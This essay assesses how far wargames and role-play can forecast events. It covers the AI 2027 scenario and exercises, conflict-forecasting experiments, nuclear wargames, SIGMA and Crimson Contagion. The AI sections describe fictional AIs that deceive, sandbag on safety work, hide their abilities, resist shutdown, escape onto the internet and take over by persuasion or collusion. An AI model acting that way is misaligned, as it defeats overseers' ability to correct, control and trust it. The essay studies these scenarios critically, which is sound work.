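RAND's designers write the second turn of an exercise before anyone plays the first. The AI Futures Project gives players more control over its exercise, in which they act out the arrival of superhuman AI and help decide whether humanity survives. But its designers still choose how fast AI improves, how likely it is to turn against people and which governments take the danger seriously. Two runs with different assumptions about governments had opposite endings.

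### Two votes, two endings

The exercise developed alongside a written scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to help build the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, and the trainers often couldn't tell whether it really was honest. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

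Researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and become suspicious when the copies get better at some safety work, which suggests that the original model had been holding back. This evidence is only circumstantial, and China's leading AI company is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches on that decision.

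In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves it, and the successor later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Both governments think they are getting a peace treaty, but in 2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts the model down and builds a weaker one whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives.

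If two committee members change sides, humanity survives, but only because of what the scenario assumes happens after the vote. The copies of Agent-4 fail to keep their stories consistent. Rival American companies hand over most of their computers without suing, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response from a research institute that has long warned about superhuman AI, objects that the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles" and calls the race ending the only realistic one. The scenario's creators partly agree, describing the slowdown's technical assumptions as optimistic in an epilogue quoted in *AI 202X*.

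They also wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and then added the other ending to show something more hopeful. They never meant to suggest that the two were equally likely.

Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, stresses a different fork in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*: whether AI systems reason in English, which people can monitor, or in strings of numbers, which they can't. He thinks it makes little difference to the scenario whether AI becomes superhumanly persuasive.

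### A dozen people and some dice

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. The group has run it more than 30 times, with players such as AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that date because it is the last point at which they feel anywhere near confident in their forecast, so the players spend the whole session in the period the designers find hardest to predict.

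Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took part in a session with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. That pace is a strong assumption, because when the scenario came out, its creators thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, even though 2027 was their single most likely year.

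Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The resulting AI wasn't evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity if it had to choose. The other players had no say in these values, though they strongly affected how much danger the players were in.

The AI was soon supposed to be much cleverer than everyone at the table, including Adler, who played it. He admits that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans than his, which makes the exercise too easy for the humans. But if the AI's player announces that it has won over a president or broken into a military network, somebody has to decide whether the attempt works, and nobody knows how persuasive such an AI would be. A generous ruling could more than make up for a mediocre plan and make the exercise too hard. Both errors grow as the AI becomes more capable, so the last rounds,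 which produce the ending, are probably the least reliable.

The AI's player also has to work out what follows from its values, and different people reach very different conclusions. In one run, every AI was misaligned, and they all refused to build a superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. In another, the American AI was on humanity's side but deliberately hid its abilities, which convinced the other Western players that it was plotting against them. In a third, the AI wouldn't help to improve AI further until people it trusted were in charge. Each choice changed the course of the game and came from one person's idea of what an AI would do.

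### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher, played in two runs, each with one government that was far more concerned about AI and far more competent than most people expect. In the first, it was the US government, and the humans won easily. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners like Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

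In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the cautious one and considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The American government and companies behaved roughly as people expect them to. This time the AIs won easily. China worked on safety and on catching up in computing power, but that gave it little influence over the Americans, who were ahead and weren't worried about a takeover.

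Kwa's explanation is about bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can go back to a race it expects to win, so China has little to offer it. A simple model shows how much depends on what Americans believe about the risk. Suppose the United States is certain to win the race unless an AI takes over, and its leaders put the chance of a takeover at *r*. Count all the benefits of advanced AI as 1 and a takeover as 0. Racing is then worth

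1 − *r*

to them. A treaty that removes the danger and leaves the United States a share *x* of the benefits is worth *x*, so they should sign only if *x* is greater than 1 − *r*. The most China can keep is therefore *r*. If American leaders put the risk at 30%, there is room for a treaty that gives China almost 30% of the benefits. If they put it at 2%, China can get at most 2%. China gains nothing from an American victory or a takeover, so it should accept any share at all, which fits the first game, where the Americans were the ones proposing a deal.

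In this model, China's competence matters only if it can change American beliefs or prospects. The designers' choice of an unworried American government may have largely decided the second game before anyone made a move.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played more aggressively. A reply to Kwa's account agreed that China's position was rough, but suggested replaying the game with China pushing hard for a deal from the start. The model partly supports this idea. If China could credibly reduce the American chance of winning to 80%, for example by threatening data centres, racing would be worth only 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 to leaders who put the takeover risk at 2%. China could then hold out for up to 21.6% of the benefits, although the threat might also start a war. The players had little time to try this, because the game began only about nine months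 before superintelligence.

Another respondent questioned the number of independent AIs, expecting thousands or millions with different goals because copies of one model can follow different instructions. The game included many AIs, but the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. A pause might be easier or harder to arrange if power weren't concentrated in a few groups, but we can't tell which from these two games.

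Persuasion also mattered more in the games than Alexander thought it did in the written scenario. Kwa concluded that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion quite early, once everyone important relied on an AI adviser, but wasn't sure that real systems would be as persuasive as the simulated ones.

The best result from the two games is the point about bargaining, which anyone can check without trusting the games. The games are much weaker evidence that a cautious America leads to survival and a cautious China doesn't. In the second game, a random draw gave the AI a desire for power, within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. With a luckier draw, the same Chinese team might have reached a good ending.

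Even without that complication, two games are very few. If the humans won half of all games whichever government was cautious, two games would produce one win and one loss half the time. Six games, three of each kind, would be more informative. If the choice of government made no difference and the humans won three of the six, all three wins would fall in the American games only one time in 20.

### Why the share of catastrophes isn't a probability

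The AI Futures Project describes its results in words. Most runs end with superintelligence, there are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a third world war. If someone went through the records of 30 runs and found that 15 had ended in catastrophe, they would be wrong to report a 50% chance of catastrophe.

Part of that 50% would come from the dice, whose odds the designers set. Suppose the AI was misaligned in 20 of the 30 runs and won 15 of those, while the ten runs with a well-behaved AI all ended well. If the designers had made misalignment half as likely, and everyone had played the same way, the share of catastrophes would have been about 25%. The players' behaviour explains why three-quarters of the misaligned AIs won, but it is no evidence of how often real AI will be misaligned. Likewise, in the earlier laboratory example, a small change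 in one assumed probability could change which option was best.

The designers also fix the starting point. Suppose there is a 20% chance that events lead to anything like the exercise's opening situation. Even if the 50% were right for that situation, it would contribute only 10 percentage points to the overall probability. The exercise doesn't cover the other 80% of possible futures, so the overall probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

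Thirty runs are also not many. If they were independent, 15 catastrophes would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere between about a third and two-thirds. But they aren't independent, because the runs share a starting point, a theory of how AI develops and, often, a facilitator from the same small team. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of *c*, then *n* runs contain as much information as

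*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 30 runs are worth about eight, and the range widens to roughly 20% to 80%. Running the exercise a thousand times would still give less information than ten independent games. A few runs by people with a different theory of AI would help more.

The players aren't a random sample either. Adler, for example, is thanked on the AI Futures Project's site for feedback on *AI 2027*, and then played in a game based on it. Such players know the subject well but are also likely to share some of the designers' expectations. Intelligence Rising's designers also refereed many of their own games.

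About 25 tabletop exercises informed the *AI 2027* scenario, which then supplied the starting point and pace for later exercises. If those later exercises resemble the scenario, that doesn't independently confirm it.

Anyone counting the catastrophic endings would also have to decide what a catastrophe is. Humanity survives the slowdown ending, but a small committee ends up with enormous power over everyone else. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sums up the earlier scenario as a prediction of either extinction or irreversible concentration of power. Counting only extinction gives one catastrophe in the two endings, but counting concentration of power as well could give two.

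The designers don't seem to derive probabilities from their games. In a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, the group's proposed deal between the United States and China. The humans easily won Kwa's first game, which resembled Plan A. That win is consistent with Kokotajlo's estimate, since a game with a 15% risk of disaster would end well 85% of the time. But the estimate is a judgement, and a few more easy wins shouldn't reduce it much.

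### Imagining a catastrophe makes it seem likelier

Players may leave with a changed estimate of the danger even if nobody counts the endings. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, describes an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

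The students had learned nothing new about the election. Carroll's explanation was the *availability heuristic*, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Earlier studies had found that people also think an event more likely after explaining how it might happen. Imagining can also affect behaviour. In a later experiment, homeowners who had pictured themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance.

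Players of an AI exercise spend hours imagining and explaining how the AI got hold of the weapons, who believed its lies and why the treaty failed. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but can't make it more probable, because a takeover that happens in one particular way can't be more likely than a takeover happening at all.

Players don't necessarily end up too worried. Someone who had never seriously considered an AI takeover may have started with far too low an estimate, which the exercise could make more accurate. A player may also learn a good argument, such as the one about China's bargaining position. The effect should work in both directions, so a session that ends with a successful pause may leave people too confident about treaties. Carroll's students did a brief task about an ordinary election, so the effect on AI experts after a four-hour session could be larger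 or smaller.

A facilitator could test whether the dice roll that sets the AI's goals changes players' beliefs about real AI. Before and after each session, the facilitator would ask players how likely real AI is to be misaligned. If players whose game had a misaligned AI raised their estimates more than players whose game had a well-behaved one, the roll would have changed their beliefs even though it contains no evidence about real AI. The test would need many sessions, but the only change to the exercise would be two short questionnaires.

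### Changing one assumption at a time

A defender of these exercises could accept all of this and still argue that their dependence on assumptions makes them useful. Game designers can change one assumption at a time, as engineers do with parts of a model, and see how much the ending changes. If it does change, people know which assumption to debate and investigate.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tries something like this with a written story. It makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, gains an ally in China's own AI, and later releases itself on the internet for any government to run. The story keeps the dates from *AI 2027* because changing too many things at once would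 make it hard to tell what caused the differences.

The new story also makes AI slightly easier to align, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI manipulation more important, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the two main changes. The same group also decides what follows from each change, so the story shows what its writers believe about the effects but can't test whether they are right. Running the exercise under both sets of assumptions would at least bring in other people's decisions.

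The AI Futures Project argues that many of the same events would happen if the story took place in 2030 or 2035, and that the speed of AI's final acceleration matters more than the date. If so, that speed is the first assumption to vary. The designers had fixed it, among other things, in the session Adler played.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss assumptions that matter only in combination. Suppose humanity survives only if the government is cautious *and* people can read the AI's reasoning. A designer who starts with a reckless government and an unreadable AI will still get a catastrophe after changing either one alone, and may conclude that neither matters.

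Testing every combination of assumptions soon takes a lot of people's time. Five assumptions with two settings each give 2^5 = 32 combinations, so three runs of each would take 96 games. With a dozen players for four hours per game, that is 4,608 hours. The AI Futures Project has looked for a developer to build an online version in which language models play the other characters, as *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes. Its main purpose is to let millions of people play, but repeated runs would also take up much less of people's time. The designers would then have to add the models' behaviour to their list of assumptions. A smaller experiment could be run without the online version. Two assumptions give four combinations, and five runs of each would take 20 games, fewer than the group has already played.

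## Do decisions made in role-play match real decisions?

There have been no AI catastrophes to check exercises against, and few real crises have closely followed an exercise, so researchers have tested role-play on ordinary conflicts that are already over. Participants act out a dispute without being told which one it is, and researchers check whether they reach the same decision as the real parties. Groups have done so about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as people who only thought about the dispute. These results support exercises in which people play against each other much more than they support games with one player.

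### Acting out a conflict

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts. In one, Dutch artists occupied a museum to demand financial support from the government. In another, American football players wanted 55% of their clubs' revenue. Participants received a short description, usually with the names disguised, and a list of three to six possible decisions. A forecast was accurate if it matched what had happened.

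Some participants, mostly students, read all the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same, using their training. Green wrote to 558 of them, and 21 sent back forecasts after spending nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

Each role-player read about a single role, then about the conflict, and joined a group with one player for every role. For a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, a group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players met, argued and conferred in private, and they could improvise as long as they stayed in character. At the end, usually within an hour, they marked the option that matched their group's decision or, if they had run out of time, the one they thought the group would have chosen.

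Green ran the role-plays for two of the six conflicts and took the results for the other four from Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001), a review of experiments going back to the 1970s. On average across the six conflicts, unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, game theorists 37% and role-players 64%, compared with 27% for picking options at random.

Most of the game theorists' lead over the students came from one case, about a harmful drug, in which the role-players had no opponent to argue with. When Armstrong (2002) left that case out in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance, and role-players were right 61% of the time.

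Critics suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. They were an employee's grievance about her pay grade, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a dispute between Iraq and Syria in 1975 over the water of the Euphrates. These are the results for the three new conflicts and five of the original ones:

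| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
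| Water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If neither method were better, that would happen only once in 2^8 = 256 times.

A single group was still wrong almost four times in ten. But the most common decision among all the groups that played a conflict was right in seven cases out of eight, compared with three out of eight for the game theorists. In the exception, the artists' sit-in, 13 of the 14 groups chose the real decision or something similar. Running several groups is therefore more reliable than running one. Armstrong recommends about ten, half working from a second description of the situation.

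Armstrong would also treat the share of groups that reach an outcome as the probability of that outcome, so if four sessions out of five end in a strike, the chance of a strike is 80%. These experiments cover eight conflicts, which is far too few to support that. Researchers would need many conflicts in which about 80% of the groups reached the same outcome, and would have to find that this outcome occurred in about 80% of those conflicts.

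Most people expect the opposite result. When Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students and professionals to guess, they typically said that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%. Executives at the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy role-played the managers of rival generators but ignored the result because it clashed with their beliefs about the market. One later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future". This story is weak evidence for role-play, though, because people are unlikely to report the exercises that managers were right to ignore.

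### Imagining a role isn't enough

Role-players don't seem to do better simply because they know more about what each party wants. Armstrong tested this by giving descriptions of the roles to 48 pairs of people, who discussed the conflict from the parties' point of view but didn't act it out. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had read nothing about the roles.

Role thinking of this kind did no better in a larger test. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, had people use it to predict decisions in nine conflicts. The 103 students were right 33% of the time, and the 27 naval postgraduates, who counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. The students made only 107 forecasts, so their lead of five percentage points over chance could easily be luck. When groups of novices acted out the same nine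 conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

The likely reason is that conflicts develop as each side responds to the other. A person thinking alone has to guess each response correctly, while in a role-play other people supply the responses.

In a branching game for one player, the author decides how the other parties react, probably by role thinking. Suppose a game about an AI company contains three pages on which a rival or a government reacts, and the author predicts each reaction correctly 33% of the time, as the students did. If the three predictions are independent, the author has about a 4% chance (0.33^3) of getting them all right. An author who had groups act out each reaction, and who was right 60% of the time, would have about a 22% chance. AI conflicts may be harder or easier to predict than the conflicts studied, but the difference in accuracy is a good reason for authors to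 have groups play a scenario before they write its branches.

The player of such a game also imagines being in a role, but only has to make one person's decision, which is easier than predicting what several people will settle on together. Green and Armstrong didn't test this easier task, so their results don't imply that solo players match real executives' decisions only a third of the time. The drug case comes closer to testing it.

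### The drug that no board would withdraw

The Upjohn Corporation sold a drug called Panalba. In the version Armstrong wrote for his experiments, the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended taking it off the market, on the unanimous advice of unbiased scientists who studied it for 20 years. Seven players act as Upjohn's board and have 45 minutes to choose one of five responses. These range from recalling the drug immediately and destroying it to continuing to market it as effectively as possible while using legal and political means to prevent a ban.

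Over 17 years, 83 boards in 12 countries played the case under conditions meant to match Upjohn's. None withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to fight the ban, as Upjohn did. Yet when 71 people without a role said what they would do as individuals, only 2% chose to fight it.

Both the role and the meeting seem to have made a difference. Armstrong describes a later study by Brief and colleagues in which 44 people played a board member who couldn't attend the meeting and had to vote in advance, and 39% of them voted to withdraw the drug. When participants in the same study met as boards, no board withdrew it.

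A solo player who takes the role of an AI company's chief executive is rather like the absent board member. If the drug result carries over, solo games will make companies look more cautious than their boards would be. One study of 44 people is weak evidence, but a designer could easily test this by giving the same AI scenario to players deciding alone and to boards of seven.

The wording of the instructions may also affect players' decisions. A designer can ask players what they would do in the position, or what they think the real person would do. Research on role-play has found that the two instructions can lead to substantially different outcomes, but it has not shown which is more accurate. Armstrong suggests running some sessions with each and trusting the forecast less if the results differ.

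The Panalba case is a weaker test of forecasting than it first appears. Green reports that Armstrong made up some details to make the harm obvious, and that Upjohn refused to help check the facts. Game theorists were also right about this case 84% of the time, more often than the role-players. They may have found it easy because the company had a plain financial interest and nobody to negotiate with. An AI company deciding whether to withdraw a profitable but dangerous model could be in much the same position. If so, people might predict its decision fairly well from its incentives, without running a game.

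### Why 60% may not carry over to AI

Every list of options in these experiments included what actually happened, or something close to it. For six of the eight conflicts in the table, someone had compiled the list after the conflict was over. Before an AI crisis, nobody would know which options to list. If the list had only a 50% chance of including what eventually happened, a method that is right 62% of the time with a complete list would be right only 31% of the time.

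Hindsight could also have affected the descriptions, because a writer who knows the ending may select facts that point towards it. The football case largely avoids both problems. Its description came from reports published in February 1982, before the owners and players began negotiating. The players went on strike for most of that season, and six of the ten groups forecast the outcome correctly. This is probably the best evidence that role-play can predict a decision nobody has yet made, but it comes from only one conflict and ten groups.

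Researchers may also have picked these conflicts because their outcomes were surprising, which would make ordinary judgement look worse than it is. Green checked for this by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-play reduced the error by 49% in the easiest and 45% in the hardest. The similar results are reassuring, but four conflicts per group is a small sample.

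Most of this research comes from Armstrong and Green, who both favour the method. Armstrong expected reviewers to reject Green's 2002 paper, so he got the editor's permission to promise that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. He then wrote a favourable commentary on it, and the two later published together. After the September 2001 attacks, Armstrong told readers of Knowledge at Wharton that for conflicts, role-playing "yields the most accurate predictions". To his credit, he disclosed the promise himself and asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study. The 2005 study was a useful extension, but Green ran it too. However, Brief and colleagues used the drug case independently, and their boards behaved like Armstrong's.

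None of the eight conflicts in the table is much like an AI catastrophe. Each had a few parties and familiar possible endings, such as a strike, a sale or a compromise. An AI crisis could involve several governments, dozens of companies and an AI system that no player knows how to imitate. The closest of the eight is probably the water dispute, with two armies massing on a border. Nine of the ten groups got it right, but so did half of the students who only read about it, so the outcome may just have been easy to predict.

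Role-play may lose its advantage when there are many sides. Students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions since 1908 to predict an American party's presidential nominee, with players representing states, interest groups and politicians. According to Armstrong, they were right about 13 of 18 nominees through 1984. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times.

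### When a game and a survey disagree

A solo decision game is close to what political scientists call a survey experiment. Researchers give randomly chosen respondents slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. In an *experimental wargame*, they do the same with whole games, changing only one feature.

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used a game and a survey to study whether people are more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have "tailored" ones, such as low-yield weapons that do less damage. In their online game, SIGNAL, three players run imaginary countries for five rounds and compete for territory, resources and infrastructure. Two of the players have nuclear weapons. They had only high-yield weapons in 209 games, and had tailored ones as well in another 216. The matching survey presented 208 people with a dispute over a military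 base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat, and asked what they would advise their leader to do.

The published results, converted from odds to percentages, look like this:

| | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which someone used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
| Survey respondents who recommended using one | 33% | 64% |

Tailored weapons multiplied the odds of nuclear use by about 3.7 in the survey (95% range roughly 2.1 to 6.6) and by 1.02 in the game (roughly 0.7 to 1.6). The ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the methods is too large to be just luck.

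The survey's format may explain some of the gap. Respondents could recommend as many policies as they liked, so they could add a nuclear option without giving up any other. If we count only each person's top recommendation, about 9% chose a nuclear option without tailored weapons and 15% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Designers of branching games should avoid letting players select several options when the real decision maker would have to choose one.

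Players of SIGNAL also had opponents who could retaliate, at least until the last round. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded that round, tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 24%, but this estimate is still compatible with no effect.

We don't know which method is closer to reality, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record also makes the 73% look strangely high. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and points to the political challenges of crossing that threshold, which scenarios tend to omit. SIGNAL's players were scoring points for an imaginary country and had no voters or allies to answer to. Players in the RAND mathematicians' Cold War game were similarly quick to use nuclear weapons. Like the share of AI exercises that end in catastrophe, the 73% isn't an estimate of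 what would really happen. Comparing two versions of the same game is safer, but the survey and the game disagreed even on how the versions compared.

Using expert players doesn't remove the problem. *Wargames as Data* (2023) discusses the International Crisis War Game, in which people with nuclear and cyber expertise play a national security cabinet for three hours. The researchers change details of the scenario, such as a cyberattack on nuclear command systems, and compare what the teams decide. Nobody plays the adversary, so according to the paper, the consequences of players' actions are "muted or lost" and their decisions can't meaningfully change the course of the game. The game's designers accepted this limitation so that they could compare teams' decisions. Designers of branching games with a fixed script make a similar compromise, although their players do see some consequences.

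### Students in place of officials

Most players in Green's experiments were students, and some of SIGNAL's were people who do small paid tasks online. Experience seems to add little to *predicting* decisions. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice forecasts across eight conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

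Acting as a leader is a different task from predicting what one will do, and there is less evidence about it. Armstrong cites a 1977 review of political role-plays which concluded that experts and novices produced similar results. In the nurses' dispute, Green ran two groups of real union negotiators, managers and mediators. They bargained for an hour and a half without agreeing, while the students typically took an hour or less. But both experienced groups thought they would eventually have reached the same settlement as the real parties. Experience may have changed how they bargained more than the settlement they were heading towards, though two groups are too few to tell.

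Reddie and Goldblum likewise found only negligible differences in overall nuclear use between games with more and fewer players who had worked in national security or knew about nuclear issues. The one exception was that each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of someone using a high-yield weapon by about 40%. The study tested six personal characteristics against several outcomes, so this result could have appeared by chance. Working in national security is also very different from advising a president during a war.

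Political scientists who use wargames tend to put more weight on who is playing. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider propose that elite players resemble real decision makers more closely than typical survey samples do. They also expect games to be more realistic than surveys because players interact and face the consequences of their choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, notes that they present these as ideas for others to test. She doubts that any player, whether an official or a student, would think as a policymaker does when millions of lives are at stake. Slides by Reddie (2024) still list elite and non-elite play among the subjects for further research.

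A proper test of whether students make the same choices as officials would need many players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a game about AI-enabled weapons in a crisis between the United States and China. Its 214 players came from universities, government, the military and the intelligence agencies, but they played in teams, so they produced only 48 decisions per move. Suppose 60% of teams of officials would escalate in such a crisis, compared with 40% of teams of students. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large, researchers would need about 95 teams of each kind, or more than 400 officials. Until someone runs such a test, designers can reasonably use students to try out a scenario, but they shouldn't report the students' choices as what a government would do.

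## How do exercise results compare with later events?

Officials have occasionally rehearsed a crisis shortly before it happened. In 1964, senior American officials played games about a war in Vietnam, months before the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. In August 2019, the US government rehearsed a pandemic that started in China. Both exercises gave good warnings, but neither changed the government's actions in time to help. AI exercises have a much shorter record, and the events of 2026 match their results only loosely.

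### The SIGMA games

The Pentagon ran ten SIGMA games about Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967. The two from 1964, in April and September, matter most because President Johnson was then deciding whether to widen the war. The players included Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, CIA head John McCone and Air Force head General Curtis LeMay. *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion, describes how the games worked. A blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, and a red team played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. The teams sent their moves to a group of experts, who decided the results and wrote the next situation.

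In every game, the American team bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the guerrillas, but the support continued. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) gives the account of Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the study that included the September game. In his account, the North responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

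According to the Hoover Institution, the games forecast a bombing campaign in early spring 1965, a marine landing at Da Nang on 26 February, the deployment of more than 500,000 troops and huge protests at home. The real bombing campaign began on 2 March 1965, and American marines landed at Da Nang six days later. The United States eventually sent more than 500,000 troops, and Saigon fell in 1975.

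The dates are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. The staff wrote the marines' arrival into the opening scenario of the September game, so no player decided it. Poole and Andrade (2013) also report in *Chairmen in Crisis* that on 30 March 1964, a week before the April game, military planners submitted a detailed plan for gradually increasing air attacks. People who know a government's plans can more easily forecast what it will do.

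The games also produced events that never happened. In the April game, Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, flew to New York and addressed the United Nations in fluent English. By the end of the September game, the American team was ordering air strikes on China.

The forecast that the North wouldn't give in was the most valuable, because American policy assumed that it would. But some of the credit should go to people who had studied the enemy, because some of those playing the North already believed this. Kempster says that the Army's chief of staff played on that side and made it clear that he wouldn't have given in. Kempster names him as General Earle Wheeler, but Wheeler had left that post in July. Wheeler's successor, General Harold Johnson, had argued in early September that harsher attacks would only increase the North's support for the guerrillas. Others on the North's team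 knew that RAND researchers had interviewed captured and defecting Viet Cong and found them highly motivated.

The historian Mark Moyar notes that SIGMA mostly tested gradual pressure, while LeMay and others wanted a sudden, heavy attack. In the September game, the American side did destroy every target on its original list without stopping the North, but the referees decided that result. The games were therefore better evidence against the policy Johnson adopted than against LeMay's alternative.

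### A correct warning and a changed decision

The games led McCone and George Ball, the under secretary of state, to lose confidence in bombing. According to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024), Ball asked his boss why they were considering air attacks when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the results. LeMay's side thought the games undervalued air power, and McNamara thought they gave too much weight to emotion and too little to calculations of damage.

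In November 1964, two months after the second game, a working group prepared three options: carry on as before, bomb hard and fast, or bomb gradually while seeking talks. Nearly all the president's advisers opposed bombing hard and fast, and the campaign that began in March 1965 followed the gradual option.

It isn't clear whether the president saw the results. Robert Johnson thought he probably had, but Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went further than McNamara. Their archival finding deserves more weight than a guess, though a conversation might have left no record. The 1965 game started on 26 July, too late to inform the president's main meetings about sending troops, which he held on 21 and 22 July. Senior officials also cut the time they had planned for hearing that game's results from a few hours to 30 minutes.

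Schneider suspects a less innocent explanation, that the games helped to keep the military chiefs busy. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the Pentagon kept running games whose results it ignored. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the November election.

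A warning that later proves correct changes a decision only if it reaches the person deciding, convinces them, and makes another option look better. Suppose a president counts the loss of South Vietnam as 100 units of harm and a bombing campaign as 5. After a game, he lowers his estimate of the chance that bombing will save the country from 40% to 10%. Bombing still looks worthwhile to him, because the harm he expects it to prevent (0.1 × 100 = 10) is greater than the 5 units it causes.

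He should change his mind if he also concludes from the game that bombing will lead to a ground war that does 40 units of harm. SIGMA did point to such a war. But Moyar argues that Johnson already expected a long and bloody war and thought leaving would be even worse, because neighbouring countries would fall to communism. Johnson couldn't learn from the games whether that was true, because the American team never tried leaving. Robert Johnson's study didn't offer a better strategy either. For an exercise to change a decision, players probably need to try the alternatives as well as the existing plan.

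### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion was much larger than SIGMA and had a different purpose. Over four days in August 2019, staff from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals practised their own jobs in an imaginary influenza pandemic. The US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists fall ill in China and carry a new virus home by plane. Doctors detect the first US case in Chicago. Play began 47 days after that case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the country.

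The scenario's writers supplied those numbers, so they say nothing about how well the exercise predicts. The useful results came from watching people try to respond:

- HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to give other departments tasks.
- It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately, and the main disaster fund probably didn't cover a pandemic.
- The country couldn't make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same supplies.
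- States didn't know how to request equipment or which office to report to.

The official in charge signed the covering letter on 9 December 2019. The government's disease control agency learned of the Covid-19 outbreak three weeks later, according to the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022).

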